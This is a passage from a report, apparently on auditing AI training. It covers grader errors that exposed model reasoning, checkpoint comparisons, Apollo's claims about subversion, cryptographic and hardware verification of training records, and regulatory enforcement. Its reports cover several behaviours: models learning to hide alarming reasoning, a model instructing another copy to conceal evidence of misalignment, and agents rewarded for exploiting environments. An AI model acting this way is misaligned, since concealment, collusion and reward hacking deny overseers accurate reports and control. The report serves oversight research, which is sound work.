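| Claude Opus 4.6, separate error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

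The 1.5 per cent may refer to only part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning, because Redwood Research found OpenAI's account unclear on this.

For this check, the auditor has to read the exact inputs the grader received, because the developer's description of the set-up may be wrong. Redwood Research thinks that reading 100 random grader inputs would probably have exposed Anthropic's larger error, if the reader knew what to look for. It estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours, and that building a process to catch such faults before training would have taken about two weeks.

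The smallest error would have been much harder to find by reading, and it may still have mattered because it was concentrated near the end of training. Redwood suggests a test that software can run on many episodes. The auditor changes only the reasoning in a stored episode and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader is using the reasoning. OpenAI found its own error after it built a system to detect graded reasoning automatically and ran it on past training.

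Establishing whether such an error did any harm is much harder than finding it. OpenAI offered two pieces of evidence that the error did no harm. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' results on a test of how well others can monitor their reasoning stayed about the same. Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had caused. The reviewer still saw roughly a 3 per cent chance that the models had learned not to mention something alarming, such as a wish for power.

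The remaining doubt comes from the size of modern training. If graders saw the reasoning in 1.5 per cent of the example model's attempts, they would see it in 3 million attempts. If that reasoning revealed a harmful goal in one in 1,000 of these, and the model lost points each time, the 3,000 penalties would train it not to reveal the goal while barely changing its average score.

Redwood suggests that OpenAI publish the following measure:

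effect = (average score with reasoning visible − average score with it hidden) / standard deviation of scores.

This would help, but an average can hide a large effect on a few episodes, so an auditor with access should also read the episodes whose scores change most.

Redwood also advises outsiders not to focus too much on this one error. A model can pick up guarded reasoning from an earlier model's outputs, and rewards for polite answers can also affect the reasoning. The check is easy enough to do every time, but passing it doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is candid.

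### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints help an auditor narrow down what caused a change in a model's behaviour. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes finding two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, for example because the later one's reasoning mentions its grader far more often. The developer would then share only the training data used between them. If the example model's developer saved 100 checkpoints during reinforcement learning, each gap would cover about 2 million of the 200 million attempts.

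Earlier checkpoints may also be easier to understand. OpenAI found that by the end of training aimed at improving abilities, a model sometimes reasoned so elaborately about its situation that researchers couldn't easily tell whether it thought it was being tested. Apollo worries that a dangerous tendency might appear partway through training and then become hidden before the final version. Testing several checkpoints gives the auditor a chance to see the tendency before it is hidden.

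A developer can run an auditor's fixed set of tests on its own checkpoints and return the results, which Apollo thinks developers could start doing immediately. Letting the auditor query the checkpoints directly is better, because auditors usually want to follow up on a strange answer. Either kind of testing can happen during training, so it needn't delay a release.

### Facts that only the developer could confirm

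METR's 2025 review of GPT-5 shows how much an outside assessor may have to take on trust. METR received access four weeks before release and assessed the model's dangerous abilities, but not whether it was aligned. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI systems that read GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

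That conclusion depends on the reasoning being honest, which depends on how OpenAI trained the model. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of facts to confirm. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements and monitoring results weren't misleading. The published report left out some details and the exact wording of the checklist, though Lucas Sato of METR said none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

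METR could test the model and read its reasoning, but it had to accept OpenAI's answers about training. Even answers given in good faith can be wrong. Before Anthropic discovered its larger error, an honest employee could have signed a false statement that graders never saw the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A useful statement has to explain how the company knows it is true. A statement about graded reasoning should name the training runs that staff checked, how and when they checked them, and any graders they left out. The person who signs it should be responsible for that part of the training. These details let an auditor repeat some of the checks, which a simple "yes" would not. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* lists demonstrations as one way to get information from staff, and watching an engineer run the check would be better than reading about it.

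METR used updated answers to a later questionnaire when it reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's faults. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing a model just before release can't determine whether this has happened, because an assessor would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

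### Good scores from training on similar cases

An auditor also needs to know how closely the training resembled the tests. Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar cases raised its test score but did not improve its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

Training material less similar to the test produced better results. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

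Two models could get the same excellent score on a safety test even if one has learned to behave well in general and the other has learned only to handle a familiar kind of question. The auditor should ask the developer for every training task and example that resembles a safety test, and then give the model new tests that the developer has never seen. If the model does well only on the familiar tests, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

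### Apollo Research's four claims

The checks so far produce many separate findings, and an auditor needs a way to decide what they add up to. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends organising an assessment around specific safety claims that the auditor tries to confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

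1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the developer used it internally.
4. The developer would detect subversive reasoning.

Apollo thinks developers must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely, which is a demanding standard. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR for GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, which seem hard to reconcile with the claim about internal use.

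The claim about training is the most important for an audit of rewards, because a model that has learned to subvert its developer may also have learned to pass tests and hide its reasoning. To check it, the auditor can search the practice attempts for subversion and look at the weights those attempts received. A positive average weight means that training made subversion more likely. A negative average is more reassuring, though the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of subversion that its graders noticed.

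| Evidence | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scored episodes | Subversive attempts are very rare and score poorly | Subversive attempts score better than honest ones |
| Graders | They penalise tampering with tests and monitors | They check only the result, however the model got it |
| Training examples | None demonstrates subversion | Some teach it directly |
| Checkpoints | No rise in subversion at any stage | A rise, even if it later disappears |
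| Log of the developer's decisions | Staff fixed faulty graders and retrained from before the fault | Staff added examples that made the behaviour look better |

The log of decisions matters because developers respond to what they see during training. If a model starts cheating, staff can repair the grader and return to an earlier checkpoint, or continue training with added examples of good behaviour. Apollo Research accepts that either response can be reasonable. But if staff repeatedly train away every visible warning sign, they may end up selecting a model whose faults they can't see. Nobody yet knows how much of this is safe, so an auditor can report how often staff did this but can't compare the number with an agreed limit.

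The auditor should also find out whether a problem came from one broken grader or from weak pressure across hundreds of tasks. Apollo expects developers to be tempted by the first explanation because a single fault is easier to fix. Through the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Rewarding this isn't necessarily the same as rewarding agents for subverting OpenAI, but it is close enough that an auditor should ask how many tasks were affected.

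The claim is much easier to refute than to confirm. A few hundred rewarded episodes of a model disabling its monitor would refute it. But if an auditor read 3,000 randomly chosen attempts by the example model and found no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or 200,000 of the model's 200 million attempts. Software can search every attempt, but only for forms of subversion that someone has already described.

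If a developer won't let outsiders read the episodes, the auditor can send the developer instructions for an AI system to search them, and get back the scores and the most suspicious examples. Apollo expects that auditors would still need some of the raw data to refine those instructions. Its assessment at OpenAI may have this difficulty, since EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed the project and that outside researchers think Apollo may not be able to reach a definitive finding.

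## Checking that the training records are true and complete

An auditor who searches a model's practice attempts or compares its checkpoints has to assume that the developer handed over the real ones. A dishonest developer could supply the records of a cleaner run, or genuine records with a few days missing. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the records describe the model the developer uses, and that they cover all of its training. Several methods can expose a false record, but finding training that the developer never recorded is much harder.

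### Fingerprints lodged during training

The simplest protection is a commitment, which is a short digital fingerprint of a file. The developer gives this fingerprint to someone else in advance. A program called a hash function computes it, and it is typically 32 bytes long whatever the size of the file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a commitment must reveal nothing about the file and must make it impossible for the developer to substitute a different file later. To meet the first condition, the developer combines the file with a secret random number before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the file's contents and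 check whether the guess produces the same fingerprint.

The example model's developer could send the regulator fingerprints of its data list, code and settings before training, and then one fingerprint for each checkpoint. If it divides the run into 1,000 segments, each covers about 596 steps and 20 billion tokens and takes 81 minutes on 10,000 chips. The regulator would receive about 32 kilobytes over the 56 days, while the 400 terabytes of checkpoints would stay in the developer's building. The regulator could also check when the fingerprints arrive. If one comes three hours late, the logs should record a crash or a rollback that explains the delay.

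One fingerprint can cover the whole data collection. The developer fingerprints each document, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of those, until one is left. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. To prove later that a certain document was in the collection, the developer shows that document and about 35 fingerprints, and keeps the other 20 billion documents private.

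The last fingerprint should match the parameter file on the servers that customers use. If the developer has compressed the model or trained it further, the two will differ, and the auditor can ask for the records of that work. Customers can't make this comparison because an online service doesn't show them which version of a model is answering.

A commitment proves only that a file hasn't changed since the developer lodged it. The file may have been false from the start, so the auditor still has to test its contents.

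### Re-running parts of the training

The most direct test is to repeat some of the training and see whether it gives the same result. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a five-step method for doing this to settle disputes over who had trained a model.

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and records the settings and the data used at each step.
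2. It encrypts, signs and timestamps this record, so that nobody else can copy it and claim the work.
3. The verifier tests whether the starting parameters look like fresh random numbers. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
4. The verifier chooses some segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each and repeats the training up to the next checkpoint.
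5. The verifier measures the distance between the new parameters and the developer's. If it exceeds a set tolerance, the record fails.

Jia and colleagues tested how closely repeated training reproduces the original model, using two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 passes over 50,000 small pictures. They measured the distance between the re-run model and the original as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. For ResNet-20, this error was about 0.1 per cent when they repeated the training one step at a time, but about 96 per cent when they repeated the whole run from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. Verifiers therefore have to restart from saved checkpoints and repeat short stretches.

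Other researchers later showed that a dishonest developer could forge records that passed early versions of this test.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with a stricter aim, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer has to show which data produced the model. Their most important addition makes it difficult to invent a record afterwards. The developer computes a number, the seed, from all its documents:

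seed = *H*(*H*(*d*₁), *H*(*d*₂), …, *H*(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the documents, and *r* is a number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the documents. If the developer later replaces a single document in its declared list, the order changes completely and no longer matches the checkpoints. When new data arrive partway through training, as in the K2 Team's run, the developer computes a new seed for them.

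They also found a cheap test that an auditor can apply to every segment. A language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The auditor measures

memorisation = average error on texts kept out of training − error on this text.

This figure should jump at the first checkpoint after the developer claims to have used the text. Choi and colleagues estimate that, with a sample of 1 per cent of the documents, their new tests would use 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, which would cost about $350,000 for the example model.

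The tests were tried on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained for the study over 18,000 steps, and on published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, the memorisation test could detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used in a segment of training. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

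Undeclared data are a bigger problem, because an auditor can't test for a text without knowing what it is. Re-running part of the training can help. When Choi and colleagues secretly mixed 5 per cent computer code into a segment of ordinary web text, the re-run parameters visibly differed from the reported ones. But they accept that their method would miss a modest addition to a few segments, so it could not reliably find a pirated book or the 250 malicious documents that might plant a hidden trigger.

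The seed doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer has to compute it before the model has made its practice attempts. An auditor could still repeat individual updates from stored attempts, but only if the developer keeps the exact tokens and probabilities, which the K2 Team's archive doesn't include.

### How many segments to check

The auditor should choose segments at random, and only after the developer has lodged its fingerprints. A developer that knew the choice in advance could make sure those segments were honest. If *k* of *N* segments are false and the auditor checks *n*, the chance of finding at least one false segment is approximately

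1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵏ.

Suppose that 10 of the example model's 1,000 segments are false. Checking 50 segments takes 5 per cent of the original computation and has only a 40 per cent chance of finding a false one. To raise the chance to 95 per cent, the auditor has to check about 260 segments, which takes about a quarter of the original computation.

| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Computing cost of those checks |
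|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 950 | $26 million |
| 10 | 40% | About 260 | $7 million |
| 100 | More than 99% | About 30 | $0.8 million |

Random checks can therefore expose a record that is false throughout, but will usually miss a problem confined to a single afternoon. Auditors can improve their odds by also re-running segments that look suspicious. Jia and colleagues re-ran the segments in which the parameters had changed most, and the memorisation test can identify others.

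Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the auditor's work. The auditor asks the developer to repeat a chosen segment of training, saving checkpoints more often, and then checks a small part of the repeated segment. For the example model, ten extra checkpoints would reduce each check from 596 steps to about 60.

Checking single steps takes even less computation if many of them are false. When 1 per cent of all steps are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and repeating 300 steps takes only 0.05 per cent of the original computation. But the auditor needs the exact parameters from just before each chosen step. Saving them for all 596,000 steps would take almost 240,000 terabytes, so the check has to happen during the run, before the computer overwrites the parameters.

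*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system for checking training records. The software fingerprints the data and parameters at every update, adds the result to a signed chain, and immediately repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The finished chain can also show whether a particular text was used in training.

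If 1 per cent of steps were checked, a developer who falsified 300 of them would be caught about 95 per cent of the time, but one who falsified only ten would be caught about 10 per cent of the time. A more basic weakness is that the checking software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That seems reasonable for their immediate purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but it is a much riskier assumption to make about a large company with billions at stake and full control of its data centre.

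### Why an honest re-run gives different numbers

Even a faithful re-run of the training rarely reproduces a checkpoint exactly. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

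*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. A graphics chip splits each large sum among thousands of small processors, and chip models divide the work in different ways. Memory delays also differ, which changes the order in which partial results arrive. The discrepancies are tiny, but every later step builds on them.

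One response is to accept small differences. The auditor runs the same segment several times to learn how much honest results vary, then sets the tolerance a little above that. Developers don't have to change how they train, but a dishonest developer can hide a small change within the tolerance.

The alternative is to control the arithmetic so that different chips give identical results. Srivastava and colleagues had the developer compute with extra digits and then round, which removes most discrepancies. A few remain where two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical models when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual,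 and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The log's size is the main obstacle to using this method on large models. For GPT-2, the log took 18 megabytes per 512-token step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged decisions. At the same rate per token, the example model's log would fill about 700,000 terabytes, and a model larger than GPT-2 would log more per token.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid the log by making every chip do its sums in the same fixed order. They work for Gensyn, a company that builds infrastructure for shared AI training. Their model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, and anyone can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. Training this way cost about five times as much as with standard software, and fingerprinting every step slowed the run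 by roughly another fifth. A fivefold increase would raise the example model's main run from $27 million to $135 million and from 56 days to 280, which a commercial developer seems unlikely to accept voluntarily.

Exact arithmetic leaves no margin for cheating within a step that someone checks, but a developer could still cheat in the steps that nobody checks. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will cover the whole run by each certifying a few steps. Volunteers can do this because the company published the data, code and checkpoints, which most developers would refuse to do.

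*Verde* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to settle disagreements between two or more parties who each carry out the whole training job. If their results differ, a referee finds the first point of disagreement and repeats only that small piece. The referee could find the disputed step among 596,000 in about 20 comparisons by checking fingerprints at the halfway point, then halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and so on. Repeating the whole job at least doubles its cost. That is affordable for a customer who has paid an unknown supplier to fine-tune a small model, but a frontier run would require a second organisation with 10,000 chips and permission to see the developer's data.

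### Proofs that keep the data secret

Every re-running method in which an outsider does the work exposes the developer's secrets to that outsider. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It is a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. For training, the statement would be that a certain training program, applied to the data behind one commitment, produced the parameters behind another. The verifier checks a short proof and never sees the data or the parameters.

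To produce the proof, the developer has to translate every operation of every training step into algebra, including making the prediction, calculating the error and adjusting the parameters. This is extremely slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single step on a small image model. According to Liu and Sharma, a faster one needs less than a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters. Suppose it takes one second, and the time rises only in proportion to the number of parameters. Each step of the example model would then take 20,000 seconds to prove, and the whole run almost 380 years. A developer could finish sooner by sharing the work among many machines, but would have to pay for all of them.

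Some researchers are more optimistic. In June 2026, Pierre Peigné, Ky Nguyen and Paul Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Cryptographers have been making these proofs faster for years, so they may become practical for large models, but nobody has yet demonstrated one near that scale.

Liang and colleagues take on an easier problem, proving a finished model's test score. The auditor decides what to measure, the developer commits to a finished checkpoint, and only then does the auditor choose the test questions. The developer runs the test and proves that the committed model got the reported score. This took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, though these times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. An auditor can check the result in under half a second.

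A proof of how a checkpoint performs would be useful when a developer refuses to let outsiders run its model, but it does not show how the developer trained the model. A model trained on stolen medical records could still receive a valid proof of its good score.

### Chips that sign what they ran

Secure hardware can help auditors verify what a chip ran. Some processors have an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents while a program is running. In a process called attestation, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program, runs it, and uses a secret key that never leaves the chip to sign a statement about what it ran. An auditor can check the signature without seeing the program's data.

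*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes three research systems of this kind. Atlas uses Intel's secure processors to record the stages of a model's development in a log that nobody can edit without being detected. Laminator produces signed statements about a model's training and behaviour. AICert links the settings, data and final parameters to a security chip's measurement of the machine as it starts up, but it handles only fine-tuning within one fixed software package.

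Attestation takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof because the chip does the training only once, though somewhat more slowly. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its defences against tampering. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip. A developer with 10,000 chips in its own building would have many chances to extract a key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats protection against well-funded physical attacks as an open research problem.

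A signature also doesn't prove that the data used in the computation was accurate or that the developer was allowed to use it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Secure computing can confirm that the report came from a certain website, but not that the report is correct. Similarly, a chip could confirm that the example model learned from a particular file, but an auditor would still have to find out whether the developer had the right to use it.

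### A neutral platform that keeps the record

Someone other than the developer could also run the training and write the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues, at Ghent University, built a small working platform that does this. A developer uploads its data, its untrained model and its settings. The platform trains the model in a sealed software container, fingerprints everything that went in and came out, and signs an AI bill of materials, which lists the components. Anyone with the platform's public key can then check whether a dataset or model matches the list.

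Keeping the record added about 0.4 seconds to each job, including jobs that took almost four minutes. The platform's restrictions are a bigger drawback. Developers can't run their own code, because it might falsify the record. They can choose only from approved procedures, which so far cover simple classification and prediction tasks. The tests ran on one consumer graphics card. The platform doesn't evaluate the data, so it would certify a model trained on biased or poisoned material.

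Frontier developers write much of their own training software and change it during a run, so they could not work under these rules. They would also have to hand their data and parameters to the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding secure hardware later, so that developers could run more of their own code without being able to alter the record. A platform backed by a public body could be practical much sooner for smaller companies that use standard methods, such as those in Europe's regulatory sandboxes.

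### How the methods compare

| Method | Extra cost | Secrecy | What the auditor has to trust | Largest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running segments, with a tolerance | Storage, plus the share of the run that the auditor repeats | Auditor sees data, code and parameters | The tolerance, and the machines used for the re-run | 124 million parameters |
| Exact re-running | About five times the normal training cost | Everything public in Gensyn's version | Very little, if others check every step | 1.6 billion |
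| Replay during the run | Up to 19% more time | Data and parameters can stay private | Sealed software on the developer's machines | 2 billion |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Far more than the training itself | Nothing revealed | The cryptography | About 10 million |
| Secure hardware | Some loss of speed | Data and parameters can stay private | The chip maker and its defences against tampering | Research systems only |
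| Neutral platform | 0.4 seconds per job | Platform sees everything | The platform's operator | Small models on one consumer chip |

Re-running with a tolerance is the closest to being usable on a frontier model, because developers already save checkpoints and would not have to change their software. But the example model is about 1,600 times larger than the GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues re-ran, and 200 times larger than the largest Pythia model in their memorisation tests, so the tolerances and tests may not work as well at that size. The developer would also have to keep all 1,000 checkpoints, instead of the 120 it would keep under the K2 Team's schedule. It would have to save the running averages that the training software uses to set the size of each adjustment too, and these usually take up more space than the parameters.

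The secrecy problem is manageable if the re-run takes place on the developer's premises. Choi and colleagues suggest using an isolated set of computers that both sides trust. If the auditor used the developer's normal machines, the developer could tamper with the result.

### Runs that nobody declared

Re-running, proofs and signatures all test a run that the auditor has been told about. The auditor can still detect some undisclosed training before or after that run. If the developer trained the model before the official first step, the starting parameters won't look random. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a statistical test detected the difference after an average of seven steps on ResNet-20 and a single step on ResNet-50. With a seed, the auditor can compute exactly what the starting parameters should be. If the developer trained the model after the official last step, the final fingerprint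 won't match the file on its servers.

Other models may also have contributed to the final model. The K2 Team merged five separately trained copies of its largest model, and much of the training data came from other models. A complete record therefore includes a separate record for each of those copies and each private model that generated data, along with any abandoned branches of training. If the developer lodges a fingerprint of every checkpoint as it is saved, it can't quietly omit the branches that went badly.

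A separate, secret run leaves no such traces, but an auditor can look for one by asking the developer to account for all the computing available. A site with 10,000 chips supplies 87.6 million chip-hours a year. The developer would have to divide these among declared training runs, small experiments, customer service, repairs and idle time, and the auditor would compare the figures with logs from the software that assigns jobs to chips.

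The example model's pre-training used 13.5 million chip-hours. If 5 per cent of the year's total, or 4.4 million chip-hours, remained unexplained, that would be enough for 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the same efficiency, about a third of the pre-training compute. The model's whole reinforcement learning stage would need only about 1.8 million chip-hours, or 2 per cent of the year's total. The accounts would have to be accurate to within 1 or 2 per cent before auditors could rule out a hidden stage that changed the model's behaviour.

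Electricity records are harder for a developer to falsify, since the power company has its own copy, but they are a crude measure of computation. Gensyn's chips drew about half their maximum power while doing useful arithmetic at about 5 per cent of their top speed. Standard software on the same machines reached 27 per cent of top speed. A power bill can show that a supposedly idle building was busy, but a secret run on 500 of 10,000 chips could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation in power use.

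Future chips might keep better records themselves. O'Gara and colleagues discuss secure meters that would report how much computation a chip had done, and ways to verify which chips were connected to each other. These connections can help reveal a large training run, which needs very fast links between many chips. Specialised AI chips are also rare enough to track. In 2023 they made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced, and a handful of companies controlled their design and manufacture. A regulator could compare sales records with the chips it finds in declared data centres and investigate any that are missing.

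An auditor would still have to work out what the chips were doing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists classifying and verifying computing workloads among the unsolved problems. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends part of its training generating answers, much as it does when serving customers.

Employees may be the best source of evidence. One engineer can edit a log, but a large secret training run needs a team, a budget and weeks of machine time, and many employees would notice that the chips were unavailable. An auditor can ask several of them separately what was running in a given week, then compare their answers with the job logs. Protected channels for whistleblowers, such as those the EU's AI Office has opened, let staff report a secret run without waiting for an auditor to ask. Relying on employees works less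 well if the run took place on rented chips in another country and only a few people knew about it.

A false record is easier to catch than a missing one because the auditor can test what the developer has claimed. The auditor can check randomly chosen parts of the record and calculate the chance of finding an error. But there is no list of undeclared runs to sample from, so the auditor can't calculate the chance of having missed one. At most, the auditor can honestly report what share of the computing at known sites the developer has accounted for.

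## Acting on what an audit finds

An auditor who finds a false record or a grader that rewards cheating can rarely force the developer to act. That power belongs to the developer's managers and, in some cases, to regulators and courts. Regulators' powers come mostly from laws on privacy, consumer protection and product sales, so what a regulator can do depends on the kind of fault as well as how dangerous it is.

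### Who can order what

The table lists responses roughly from mildest to most severe, although a small fine can hurt a company less than a short halt.

| Response | Who can order it in December 2026 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | The developer's managers; the European Commission | Any finding the managers accept; for the Commission, signs of a breach |
| Public report | Usually nobody, but an auditor can publish if its contract allows | Whatever the contract requires |
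| Retraining | Data protection authorities; arguably the Commission | Unlawful use of personal data, or a serious concern about systemic risk |
| Delayed or restricted release | The Commission, for the EU market | Grounds for thinking the measure necessary and appropriate |
| Halted run | Data protection authorities, if the run uses personal data | Signs of unlawful use, sometimes before a full investigation |
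| Deletion of the model | Data protection authorities; the US Federal Trade Commission | Unlawful collection or use of the data |
| Fine | The Commission; data protection authorities; courts | A breach of the law |

Correcting a fault privately is the quickest response and suits most faults. If managers ignore a serious fault, the auditor needs someone else to tell, so the escalation terms in an embedded assessment matter.

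The cost of retraining depends on where the fault lies. If one of the example model's graders was faulty, the developer could go back to the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and repeat that stage, which would take about 1.8 million chip-hours, or about $3.6 million at $2 an hour. If the fault was in the 2 million medical documents, the developer would have to start again, at a cost of $27 million. Spread evenly over 596,000 steps, the documents come to about three per step, so no useful checkpoint predates them. Researchers have methods for making a model forget particular documents, but can't yet guarantee that nothing remains.

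California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks SB 53, and a developer that fails to follow its own risk plan is in violation. If the plan promises to stop a training run after a certain test result, an auditor who proves that staff saw the result and continued the run has found a violation. Because specific promises can expose companies to penalties, companies have a reason to write vague plans.

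California has also gone to court over conduct before release. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, claiming that it failed to secure and monitor its models during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### Privacy regulators that stopped training

In June 2024, Meta was about to train AI models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, asked it to wait, and Meta agreed. The regulator had not found that Meta had broken the law. During the pause, Meta improved its notices to users and made it easier for them to object. In May 2025 the regulator let the plan proceed, a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request for an injunction, and Meta started training. The pause lasted about 11 months and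 ended without a fine.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority formally ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It cited preliminary evidence that users had too little information, that objecting was too difficult and that the data included children's posts. It lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta promised clearer notices and a simpler objection form and agreed to exclude under-18s' data for the time being.

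Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais, about $9,000 at the time, for each day it disobeyed the order. Keeping the example model's 10,000 chips idle for a day costs more than 50 times as much, so a developer that cared only about money would have kept training. Meta obeyed for other reasons, including its wish to keep operating in Brazil.

Both authorities still have these powers. Under EU data protection law, an authority can restrict or ban the use of personal data, and Ireland's can also ask the High Court for an urgent order. It did so in August 2024 over the training of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and X agreed to stop using certain European users' posts. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, advised that an authority may order a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully if a milder measure would not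 be enough.

But the grounds for using these powers have narrowed. Developers learned from Meta's case which safeguards the Irish regulator will accept for training on public posts. A privacy regulator also can't stop a training run merely because a grader rewards deception.

### Orders to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone further than a halt. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of users who had closed their accounts.

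In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) agreed to destroy any algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled over facial recognition cameras that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. It had to delete the images and the models built from them, and accept a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

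A company that pays a fine but keeps the model still profits from the data, and deletion deals with that incentive. But these companies had small, specialised models and settled their cases, so courts have not decided whether deletion would be proportionate for a large language model. If one training document in 10,000 was unlawful, as in the example model, the developer would argue that deleting the whole model was excessive, and the FTC could reply that nobody can delete only the unlawful part.

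A deletion order would also have to address any later models trained on the model's output. If the example model had already generated training data for a successor, deleting its parameters would leave some of what it had learned in the successor. An auditor's record of which model generated which dataset would then determine which later models the order could cover.

The FTC still has its legal authority but seems less willing to use it against AI companies. In December 2025 it withdrew an order from the previous administration against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order a burden on innovation. That order did not require deletion. Clear deception or misuse of children's data still seem the most likely grounds for a new deletion order.

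### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

The EU is the only authority here with corrective powers written for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three measures that the Commission has been able to request since 2 August 2026:

- steps to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and legal representation;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk;
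- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Although the article calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. It can first hold a structured dialogue. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments then, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter (ai-act-law.eu).

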